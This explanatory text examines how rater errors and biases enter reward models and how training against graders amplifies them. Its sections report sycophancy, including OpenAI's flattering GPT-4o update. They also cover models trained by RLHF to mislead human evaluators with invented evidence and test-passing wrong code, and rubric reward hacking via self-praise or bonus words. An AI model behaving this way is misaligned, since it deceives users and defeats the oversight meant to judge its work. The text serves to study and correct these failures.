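### Which errors a grader can learn

Random errors cancel when a grader averages over items it can't tell apart, which leaves

grader's score = average quality + average systematic error

A grader inherits an error in full only if it can recognise the items that raters misjudge. Suppose right answers deserve a 4 and wrong ones a 2, but raters give fluent wrong answers a 2.5. If one fluent answer in five is wrong and the grader can't tell which, it gives every fluent answer 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 3.7, when the correct average is 3.6. The raters' half-point error on wrong answers is spread across all fluent answers, raising their average score by a tenth of a point.

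Rater errors whose cause doesn't appear in the transcript can still pass into the model if they correlate with something that does. If tired raters score half a point too low on Friday afternoons, and the service saves its refund disputes for then, the grader learns to take half a point off refund disputes, even though no rater was biased against them.

### How a small shift becomes a lasting score gap

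Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use the Bradley–Terry model to trace how an error of this kind could enter a reward model. They suggest that raters who work under sustained stress may come to prefer replies that offer immediate, unconditional reassurance. If stressed raters make a fraction f of the comparisons, and stress raises their chance of choosing the reassuring reply by δ, the overall chance of choosing it rises from p₀ to

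p = p₀ + f·δ

With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a preference of 0.50 becomes 0.53. The two replies would have had equal scores before the shift, but the reassuring one now scores higher by ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12.

This gap is small for one pair of replies. But if the same shift recurs across a class of prompts, the reward model gives reassuring replies a consistent advantage on those prompts, even after the raters have recovered. The same three-point rise also widens the gap more when raters already favour one reply. A rise from 0.90 to 0.93 widens it by 0.39.

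Shared working conditions make the shift harder to detect. Suppose 1,000 raters each make one comparison and work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgments in the same group. The standard correction for clustered data divides the number of raters by

1 + (200 − 1) × 0.1 = 20.9

which leaves the equivalent of about 48 independent raters. With so few, chance typically moves the measured preference by about seven percentage points, so an auditor could easily miss a shift of three. The correlation doesn't change the average shift itself, which remains in the training data.

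None of these results were measured. The score gap follows from the Bradley–Terry model and the assumption that the reward model fits the preference exactly, and the values of f, δ and the correlation are illustrations. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite evidence of psychological strain among annotation workers, but it comes mainly from content moderation and doesn't show that strain changes which replies people prefer. The calculation applies to any error that many raters share, but whether stress causes such an error is still unknown.

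### Severity and halo

Severity is a rater's tendency to score everything too low or too high. A grader trained on several raters' scores learns a mixture of their severities. Pairwise preferences avoid this problem because taking a point off both answers doesn't change which one a rater prefers.

Trained raters can be very similar in severity, but language models prompted to grade often aren't. Sunkavalli's *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared the two on English school essays. Two trained people differed by about 1% of the score range, whereas the average scores of 11 models were spread over 15% to 33% of it. Even after allowing for the comparison of 11 models with only two people, severity varied 8 to 15 times as much among the models. On Brazilian exam essays marked out of 1,000, the harshest and most generous of 12 models were 219 points apart, although their correlations with human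 scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. Averaging repeated scores from one model made them steadier but no more accurate. Nobody had fitted these models to the essay scores, so their severity can't have come from the people who marked the essays.

A machine-learning grader can also be stricter than people. *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025) found that a machine-learning model was the strictest scorer and a language model the most lenient, with human raters in between. A fitted model can become stricter than its raters by always giving the most likely score. If raters give full marks to 40% of a group of answers that the model can't tell apart, and the same lower score to the rest, the model will give full marks to none of them.

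Halo is the influence of an overall impression on scores for separate qualities. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found it when crowdworkers checked language models' answers for ten kinds of error. Some of the answers were replies to a different request. The crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, even though neither depends on the request and the instructions said to judge each kind of error separately.

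A grader trained on these labels would learn to mark irrelevant answers as inaccurate too. Its accuracy score would partly measure relevance, so a rubric that added the accuracy and relevance scores would penalise irrelevance twice. Prompted graders also show a halo effect, though Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that they show more of it than trained people.

The questions that raters answer first also affect their overall scores. In Hosking and colleagues' study, one group checked for specific errors before giving an overall score, and another gave only the overall score. In almost every case, the first group's scores were more strongly correlated with the errors. So two services that hire similar people to rate the same chats could train different graders if their rating forms differ.

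### Confident tone and length

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They told language models to answer either cautiously or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", then had crowdworkers look for errors. The researchers checked a sample of the answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found factual errors, excluding refusals.

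| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, and they knew what they were testing, so their ranking of the three styles is uncertain. But the gap between the crowdworkers and the researchers on assertive answers is much too large to be due to chance.

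Tone is visible in the text, so a grader can learn to treat confidence as a sign of accuracy. Overall quality scores correlated with perceived assertiveness at 0.68. Some of that correlation may be justified, because good answers may also sound more confident.

Raters also preferred longer answers, until the answers became repetitive. It is hard to say how much of this preference is an error, since a longer answer may be more thorough. If the long answers in a training set are nearly always the thorough ones, the grader may learn to reward either length or thoroughness. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't resolve this kind of ambiguity. Including a few long, empty answers would help.

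The overall correlation between length and score can fail to reveal a length bias. When Oprea and Bâra analysed their reward models, features such as length had weak effects by themselves but influenced the scores in combination with other features. For example, a model might score longer advice higher but longer refusals lower, and the two effects could nearly cancel in the overall correlation.

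### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's habit of seeking approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's preference dataset. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, then used a regression to estimate how each feature affected raters' choices. Other things being equal, a single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by up to about six percentage points. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a move from 50% to 56% is a gap of 0.24, twice the gap in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though raters also rewarded truthfulness.

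That analysis counted all agreement together, although agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones in three datasets. A language model judged whether each user's claim was valid and how far each reply supported it. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more supportive reply was preferred than the less supportive one.

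| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement in HH-RLHF was therefore appropriate. Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies to their own questions, is more worrying because voters favoured support most strongly when the user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid. Community Alignment's annotators, from five countries, slightly preferred replies that didn't support such claims. The datasets also contain different questions and replies, so the difference in raters doesn't fully explain the contrast.

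Appropriate ratings can still produce a sycophantic grader. If most users in the training data are right, raters will usually reward agreement with them. A grader that can't tell valid claims from invalid ones will then reward agreement with both, just as the grader in the earlier example rewarded all fluent answers.

Experiments with users gave results similar to the Chatbot Arena votes. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of sycophantic replies 9% higher than that of other replies. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with about a third if they had no preference. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood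 them best, but not that it gave the most useful advice. Yet people often mention truthfulness when asked what they want from AI, according to *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026). Raters' preference for sycophancy is probably a greater risk for a service that learns from its customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings than for one that hires outside raters, because the customers are rating replies to their own opinions.

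### Dialect

The evidence that models inherit dialect bias is strongest for toxicity labels. Sap and others (2019), as described in *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025), found that tweets in African American Language were more likely to be labeled "offensive". Dialect is visible in the text, so a classifier trained on these labels can learn to associate the dialect with offensiveness.

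Mire and colleagues then tested 17 reward models. They used software to rewrite a benchmark's prompts, preferred replies and rejected replies in African American Language. Every model picked the preferred reply less often after the rewriting. The drop averaged four percentage points and was statistically significant for 12 models. One model favoured a refusal when the user asked "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but favoured a reply that gave a PIN when the user asked "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

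All 17 models also scored the rewritten replies lower than the originals. But when Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six models scored the mainstream version significantly higher and nine scored the African American Language version higher. The software's awkward phrasing may therefore explain part of the first result. The second test has a weakness too, because the texts had no prompt, which is an unusual input for a reward model.

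A follow-up, *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026), also found no uniform penalty. Elle gave ten reward models the same problems in both dialects, with the same correct answer attached. Pooled across models, scores were higher for standard English on algorithm problems and for African American Language on logic and planning problems. The differences were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation.

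Neither study compared the ratings behind these reward models across dialects, so neither can show that a penalty came from raters. A model could also do worse on African American Language because its training data contained less of it. In that case, even fair ratings of mainstream English wouldn't prevent the gap.

### When raters can't check the answer

A grader that catches mistakes the raters missed agrees with them less, as the example of the wrong refund dates showed. When raters can't check answers at all, training can therefore favour a grader that predicts which answers convince them over one that identifies true answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters compare 100 pairs, each with one true and one false answer. The true answer is more convincing in 80 pairs and the false answer in 20, and raters choose the more convincing answer 90% of the time.

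| What the grader rewards | Agreement with raters when the true answer is more convincing (80 pairs) | Agreement when the false answer is more convincing (20 pairs) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 72 | 2 | 74 |
| Persuasiveness | 72 | 18 | 90 |

The grader that rewards persuasiveness fits these choices better. If the sample happened to contain none of the 20 misleading pairs, both graders would agree with the raters 90% of the time. The ratings would then be no help in choosing between them, and the difference would appear only when false answers that sounded right came up in the service.

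In a similar experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote or generated replies to users who believed them. Crowdworkers without internet access chose between a reply that explained the user's mistake and one that convincingly agreed with it. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The crowdworkers weren't the users who held the mistaken beliefs, so flattery can't explain their errors.

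The reward model used to train Claude 2, an earlier Anthropic model, made the same kind of mistake. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it preferred the sycophantic reply 45% of the time. When the correction had no explanation, it preferred the sycophantic reply for 95% of all misconceptions. The test was severe because each sycophantic reply was the best of 4,096 attempts. The reward model had also learned from a mixture of human and AI judgments, so its mistakes can't all be attributed to human raters.

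Raters may not have time to check an answer even when they are able to. The crowdworkers who found factual errors in only 2.2% of assertive answers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. Hosking and colleagues paid them £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour, which works out at less than three minutes to read a request and two answers and check both for several kinds of error. If raters skip the check, their labels will be much the same as if they had been unable to do it.

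### Mistakes that don't repeat

A grader mostly doesn't learn erratic mistakes, which is one reason it can be more accurate than a single rater. If raters prefer A with probability P, and a fraction s of their choices get reversed at random, the recorded preference is

P′ = P(1 − s) + (1 − P)s

If A would win 90% of comparisons without errors (P = 0.9) and 30% of choices are reversed at random (s = 0.3), A wins 66% of them. The Bradley–Terry gap between the two answers shrinks from 2.2 to about 0.7. Random reversals don't change which answer wins on average unless they affect at least half of the choices.

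In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF after reversing some of the labels at random. Reversing 10% of them lowered a small model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected replies shrank much faster, and halved when about 16% of the labels were reversed. Halving the gap in a larger model took twice as many reversed labels. A developer who monitored only accuracy could therefore miss a serious loss of information about how strongly people prefer one answer over another.

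The damage depends heavily on which labels are wrong. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the clearest preferences, the models kept most of what they had learned, but they lost nearly all of it when the 30% with the closest preferences were reversed instead. The second result matters because raters are more likely to make mistakes on close pairs, but it is a worst case, since real raters would get many of those pairs right.

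Raters also don't reliably notice a wrong label. Wu had 50 people choose between AI replies and then explain their choices. In 200 trials, the page showed them the reply they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They missed the switch 91% of the time, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected reply. So a rater's later explanation is weak evidence that the recorded choice is the one they made.

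Noise in the labels can also make a grader rely more on length. When one of Wu's models trained on the original labels, the correlation between reply length and score was 0.16. When half of the labels were reversed, the correlation was 0.39. Those labels contained no information about what people preferred, so the model couldn't have learned from them to favour long replies. A grader's preference for length therefore doesn't prove that its raters preferred long replies.

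### Biases from the base model

A reward model usually starts as a language model and can keep preferences it had before seeing any ratings. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and compared the scores for possible answers. Models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love". The same difference appeared in the probabilities the original language models gave to these words.

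Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical preferences and settings to rule out differences in the ratings as the cause. The gap narrowed during training but hadn't closed after about 77,000 comparisons. Removing most of the difference between these two base models took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and a reward model built on a third, Qwen, still differed from both at that point. Another team's pair of reward models, trained with a method that preserves more of the base model, showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons.

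One-word answers are a narrow test, and few raters compare replies about the greatest thing in the world. The base model's preferences are probably most likely to survive training on subjects that the ratings rarely cover. Far fewer ratings may be enough to override the base model on a question that raters answer often and consistently, such as whether a rude reply is worse than a polite one. But a chat service with 1,000 rated chats has about a hundredth of the data that Christian and colleagues needed, so its grader's standard may come more from the base model than from its raters on anything they seldom considered.

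## What happens when a system is trained to score well?

When a chat service trains its assistant to get higher scores from a grader, replies that the grader overrates become more common. The grader's mistakes don't change what the assistant writes if the service uses it only to measure quality, so a grader that is accurate enough for measuring may be unsafe to train against.

### Choosing the highest score

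The simplest way to optimise against a grader is best-of-n sampling. The assistant writes n candidate replies, and the service sends the one with the highest score.

Suppose 1% of candidates falsely promise an instant refund. They deserve a 1, but the grader gives them a 5. Half of the other candidates deserve a 3 and half deserve a 4, and the grader scores them all correctly. Its average error across all candidates is only 0.04 points (the numbers are invented). The table shows what happens to the replies the service sends:

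| Candidates per reply | Chance of sending a false promise | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3.52 | 3.48 |
| 5 | 5% | 4.02 | 3.82 |
| 10 | 10% | 4.09 | 3.71 |
| 100 | 63% | 4.63 | 2.10 |

Choosing from five candidates improves quality, because at least one of them is usually a 4. With 100 candidates, a false promise appears 63% of the time and is always chosen. The average error among the chosen replies is then 2.5 points, more than 60 times the average among all candidates.

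Random errors do less harm. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that if quality and error are independent and normally distributed,

expected gain in quality = gain in score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

The fraction is the same formula as reliability. If it is 0.8, a reply that scores 3 points above average is about 2.4 points better than average. Quality therefore rises with the score, though by less. It falls as scores rise only when the errors violate one of these assumptions, as the false promises do.

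Reinforcement learning goes further than choosing among candidates. The model writes replies, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. When the grader is a reward model fitted to human ratings, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After many rounds, the model may write replies that it would almost never have written before and that are unlike any the raters saw.

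### Over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much a model can be optimised before its real quality falls. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and checked the results with the large one.

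At first, both scores rose. Then the large model's score peaked and fell, while the small model's score kept rising. For best-of-n sampling, the large model's score followed the curve

reference score = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how much the distribution of answers has changed. The early gain depends on α and the later decline on β. The score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using data from up to 1,000 candidates, then successfully tested it with up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the last term is β log d instead of βd.

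Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. These reward models were built on GPT-3, however, and newer models may need fewer comparisons. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model had much the same effect as stopping the training early.

In this experiment, the substitute for human raters was right by definition, so the decline came entirely from the small models copying it imperfectly. A reward model that copied real raters perfectly would avoid the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, but it would also copy the raters' mistakes, such as rewarding a false answer they believed.

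Some newer methods train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods also over-optimise, judging by how often GPT-4 preferred the results. Correcting for length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit formula for the effect of the number of comparisons, so a developer can't use their results to work out how many ratings to collect.

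*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the outcome depends on how accurate the reward is among the very best answers. In the refund example, the grader was right about 99% of candidates, but its errors were all at the top of the scale. Such errors are easy to miss when measuring only overall agreement with raters.

### How training amplifies agreement

Raters sometimes prefer replies that agree with the user, even when the user is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training turns that preference into more agreement with false statements. They assume an idealised form of training that multiplies the probability of each reply by

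e^(β × score)

and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. This β is different from the one in the curve above. It measures how strongly training favours high scores.

Suppose a user says something false, and the untrained model agrees 20% of the time. Raters choose the agreeing reply over the correction 70% of the time, which is a Bradley–Terry gap of 0.85. Each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by e^0.85, or about 7/3. The model agrees 37% of the time at β = 1, 58% at β = 2 and 95% at β = 5, which is above the 70% rate at which raters chose agreement.

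Real replies vary in score, so training increases agreement exactly when the average of e^(β × score) is higher among agreeing replies than among corrections. When training is weak, it is enough to compare the two groups' average scores, and Shapira and colleagues call the difference the mean reward gap. The size of the effect also depends on the untrained model. If that model almost never agrees with a false statement, training has few agreeing replies to reinforce.

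Strong training can reverse the result. Suppose every correction scores 0, while 99% of agreeing replies score −1 and the other 1% score 5. Agreeing replies score lower than corrections on average, and at β = 0.5 agreement falls from 20% to 15%. But at β = 1 it rises to 32%, because training has made the few agreeing replies that score 5 much more common. A developer who checked only the average scores would have expected agreement to fall.

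Shapira and colleagues calculate the mean reward gap from raters' choices between an agreeing reply and a correction. They convert the share of raters who choose each agreeing reply into a Bradley–Terry gap, then average the gaps. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters exactly, a positive mean gap shows that agreeing replies get a higher reward than corrections on average.

One kind of reply can win most comparisons and still score lower on average. For example, ten agreeing replies might each be compared with the same correction. If 55% of raters prefer each of the first nine to the correction, but only 5% prefer the tenth, agreement wins nine of the ten comparisons. Yet the average gap in log-odds is about −0.11, because the one large loss outweighs the nine narrow wins.

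To measure how often reward models score agreement above correction, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they had a language model write 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored the replies with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

They then used best-of-n sampling with ordinary replies, which the model wrote without being told to slant them either way. Choosing from more candidates made the model agree with the mistake more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the rest. Optimisation therefore made replies more truthful on most prompts, which an overall figure for sycophancy could hide. The reward gap had been measured on replies from a different model, so this was a fair test of whether it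 predicts behaviour.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, λ, from the score of any reply that agrees with a false statement:

λ = (1/β) × ln(average of e^(β × score) for agreeing replies / the same average for corrections)

If the result is negative, the penalty is zero. In the example with the 70% preference, λ is 0.85, which cancels the gap and keeps agreement at 20%. This penalty changes the trained model less than any other way of stopping agreement from rising, but it doesn't remove the agreement that was there before training.

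Shapira and colleagues proved this result but didn't train a model with the penalty. They cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. To apply the penalty, the developer would need software that recognises both false statements and agreement with them, and a model could learn to agree in ways that the software misses. The model might also learn to exploit a different bias once the penalty had removed this one.

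Shapira and colleagues also suspect that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, because people may reward a reply that shares their misconception. They didn't test this, but users who rate replies are rating answers to their own prompts.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the problem worse. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment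 separating the effects of the changes.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and so did an A/B test that gave the new model to a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the new reward was based on. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will do well in a test that counts those ratings.

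The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the later account, OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B results were good, to take testers' impressions more seriously, and in some cases to let volunteers try a model before release. It didn't say it would stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong,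 so the signal is still useful if other rewards counterbalance it.

### Wrong answers that convince people

A false answer with a good argument is harder to spot than flattery, which is fairly easy to notice after a few days of using a model. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes well-argued false answers more common.

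In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers trained the models with rewards meant to resemble human judgment, then asked people to judge answers from before and after training. Thirty-five people judged the reading answers; they could read the passage and had three minutes per answer. Ten students judged the programs; they could run their own tests and had ten minutes per program. The table shows how often each group accepted wrong answers as correct.

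| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model fitted to judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of answers that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after the system was trained, but the share that were correct barely changed. The evaluators tried at least as hard as before. When checking programs, they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests.

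The trained models made more consistent arguments and invented more plausible evidence, including statistics. Their programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. One wrong program passed all the students' tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's wrong program usually failed the students' first test, even though it passed 58.3% of the full set.

A later replication casts doubt on how much of this would happen in ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report that the original study's code cut the reading passages so short that about 87% of questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models were not given the passages. The language model could rarely find the right answer, and the reward model could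 not check its answers, so training could reward little except a persuasive argument.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the version with Chatbot Arena votes, using full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of accuracy. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from using the full passages. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the other two models. They also found that the programming code cut off about a third of the problems.

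The evaluators did accept more wrong answers, so the original study still shows what can happen when the reward can't depend on the truth. It is much weaker evidence that RLHF usually has this effect. Some services could recreate the faulty conditions by accident. For example, a chat grader that never sees the refund policy can still reward a reply that sounds certain about the date.

### Written criteria as rewards

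A written rubric might be a safer reward than a single overall score, because people can read it and see what the model is being trained to do. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or science question. They then prompted GPT-4o-mini to score a smaller model's answers during training.

The best method did better than asking the grader for a score from 1 to 10. It improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and by 7% on difficult multiple-choice science questions. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than criteria written for each question.

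A second experiment separated the effect of the rubric from the effect of knowing the right answer:

| What guided the grader in training | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Reference answer only | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

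A rubric or a reference answer alone added about eight points, and a rubric based on a reference answer added twelve. But in the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so a model that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes would have kept that advantage in the test. The multiple-choice gain is smaller but more convincing, because those questions have fixed answers.

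The grader can be small. Xie, Zhao and colleagues used their small classifier of hidden states as a reward and raised a model's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643. A prompted grader nearly five times as large raised it to 0.594 and took 10.7 times as long to compute the rewards.

A model trained to score well can raise its score without doing what the score was meant to reward, which is called reward hacking. In early experiments for *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), for example, models sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer.

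In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish two causes of reward hacking. The grader may apply the rubric wrongly, or the rubric may leave out something important. To detect the first, they took the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met and measured the share that three stronger models all rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

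Many of the errors involved criteria with several parts. If a criterion requires a reply to give the refund date and explain how to track the refund, a weak grader may accept the date alone. Other errors came from the grader assuming something the answer hadn't stated, or accepting an answer just because it was on roughly the right topic. The stronger grader made the same kinds of errors, but far fewer of them.

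Training with a stronger grader didn't fix the problems with the rubric itself. On medical questions, three judges using the rubric preferred the answers of the model trained with the stronger grader on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. On a 7-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

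The rubrics may explain why. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% was for being correct or avoiding faults. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could go wrong. However, the evidence is a correlation, and the judges were all language models. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with human experts on individual criteria, which doesn't show that people would share the judges' overall preferences.

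In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) removed some of this uncertainty by adding known biases to a grader. They tested four biases separately in two kinds of task, giving bonus points for certain words, blessings, self-praise or a particular format. In six of the eight combinations, the model learned to collect the bonus while its score without the bonus levelled off or fell. With the self-praise bonus, its HealthBench score fell from 42.8 to 36.1, while the same training without a bonus raised it to 47.4.

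The model learned to exploit a bias sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. Exploitation began at step 68 of training in the earliest case and at step 478 in the latest, which was self-praise on instruction-following tasks. The pattern is tentative because it rests on only six cases. If it holds, a bonus for length would be especially easy to learn to exploit, since long answers are often thorough.

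Training against a rubric can produce the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found with reward models. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score its answers every 20 steps. On HealthBench's harder questions, the score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave rose to 72%. On science questions, the score Claude gave fell 21.5 points from its peak. If Claude were only harsher by a constant amount, it would lower every score equally, so that couldn't have produced these declines.

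Yang and colleagues tried ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that a trick for satisfying one criterion wouldn't always be rewarded. Shan and Shao similarly describe reward hacking as fitting one fixed rubric too closely. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs the rubric before training starts.

Dropping criteria helped, but the science score still fell by 16.4 points with the higher dropout rate. Stopping training at the peak would have helped much more. Without dropout, the model reached 67.5% near step 200, while even the models trained with dropout finished near 53% after 600 steps. GPT-4o-mini's scores were still rising, so they couldn't have shown when to stop. Finding the peak required the stronger grader, which cost 20 times as much to run.

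## How can inherited errors be found and corrected?

Before a service can correct its grader, it has to decide which of the raters' scores were mistakes. It can't tell from the scores alone, so every correction depends on an assumption about the raters or on evidence beyond the scores.

### A mistake or an unusual standard?

Suppose a rater fails every chat in which the assistant offers store credit. The rater may believe customers deserve cash, which is an unusual standard but not a mistake. Or the rater may want assistants to follow company policy and wrongly think the policy forbids store credit. The ratings would be the same in either case, however many chats the rater scores.

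Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They split a person into a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer who knows the person's behaviour π perfectly still knows only that

p(R) = π

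Every possible R fits this equation, because for any set of wants, some planner would produce π. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any set of wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists often do, doesn't help to work out what a person wants from their behaviour. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. One of the simplest explanations of any behaviour is that the person wants nothing and acts out a fixed routine. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite that is about as simple, in which the person has the opposite wants and acts to defeat them. For example, a rater who wants customers treated badly but always picks the score that defeats this aim gives the same ratings as a competent rater who wants them treated well.

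The argument about simplicity is less secure than the proof. Critics reply that a person's real wants and biases might be the simplest way to generate their behaviour, and that the same reasoning would stop physicists from separating the laws of nature from the universe's starting conditions. Even if the critics are right, the reversed explanation is still about as simple as the sensible one, so excluding it requires the mild assumption that raters are right more often than they are wrong.

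Inherited errors matter when the service wants to keep the raters' standard but remove their mistakes. They don't matter if the grader only has to predict ratings. To separate the standard from the mistakes, the service first has to work out how much it must assume.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the biases of simulated agents moving around a small grid. They assumed that an agent plans the same way on similar tasks, and that either it was close to optimal or they knew its goals on some of the tasks. Learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the gain was much smaller than the accuracy they lost by replacing exact planning with a neural network. For raters, the equivalent of a task with known goals is a chat for which the service already has the correct score.

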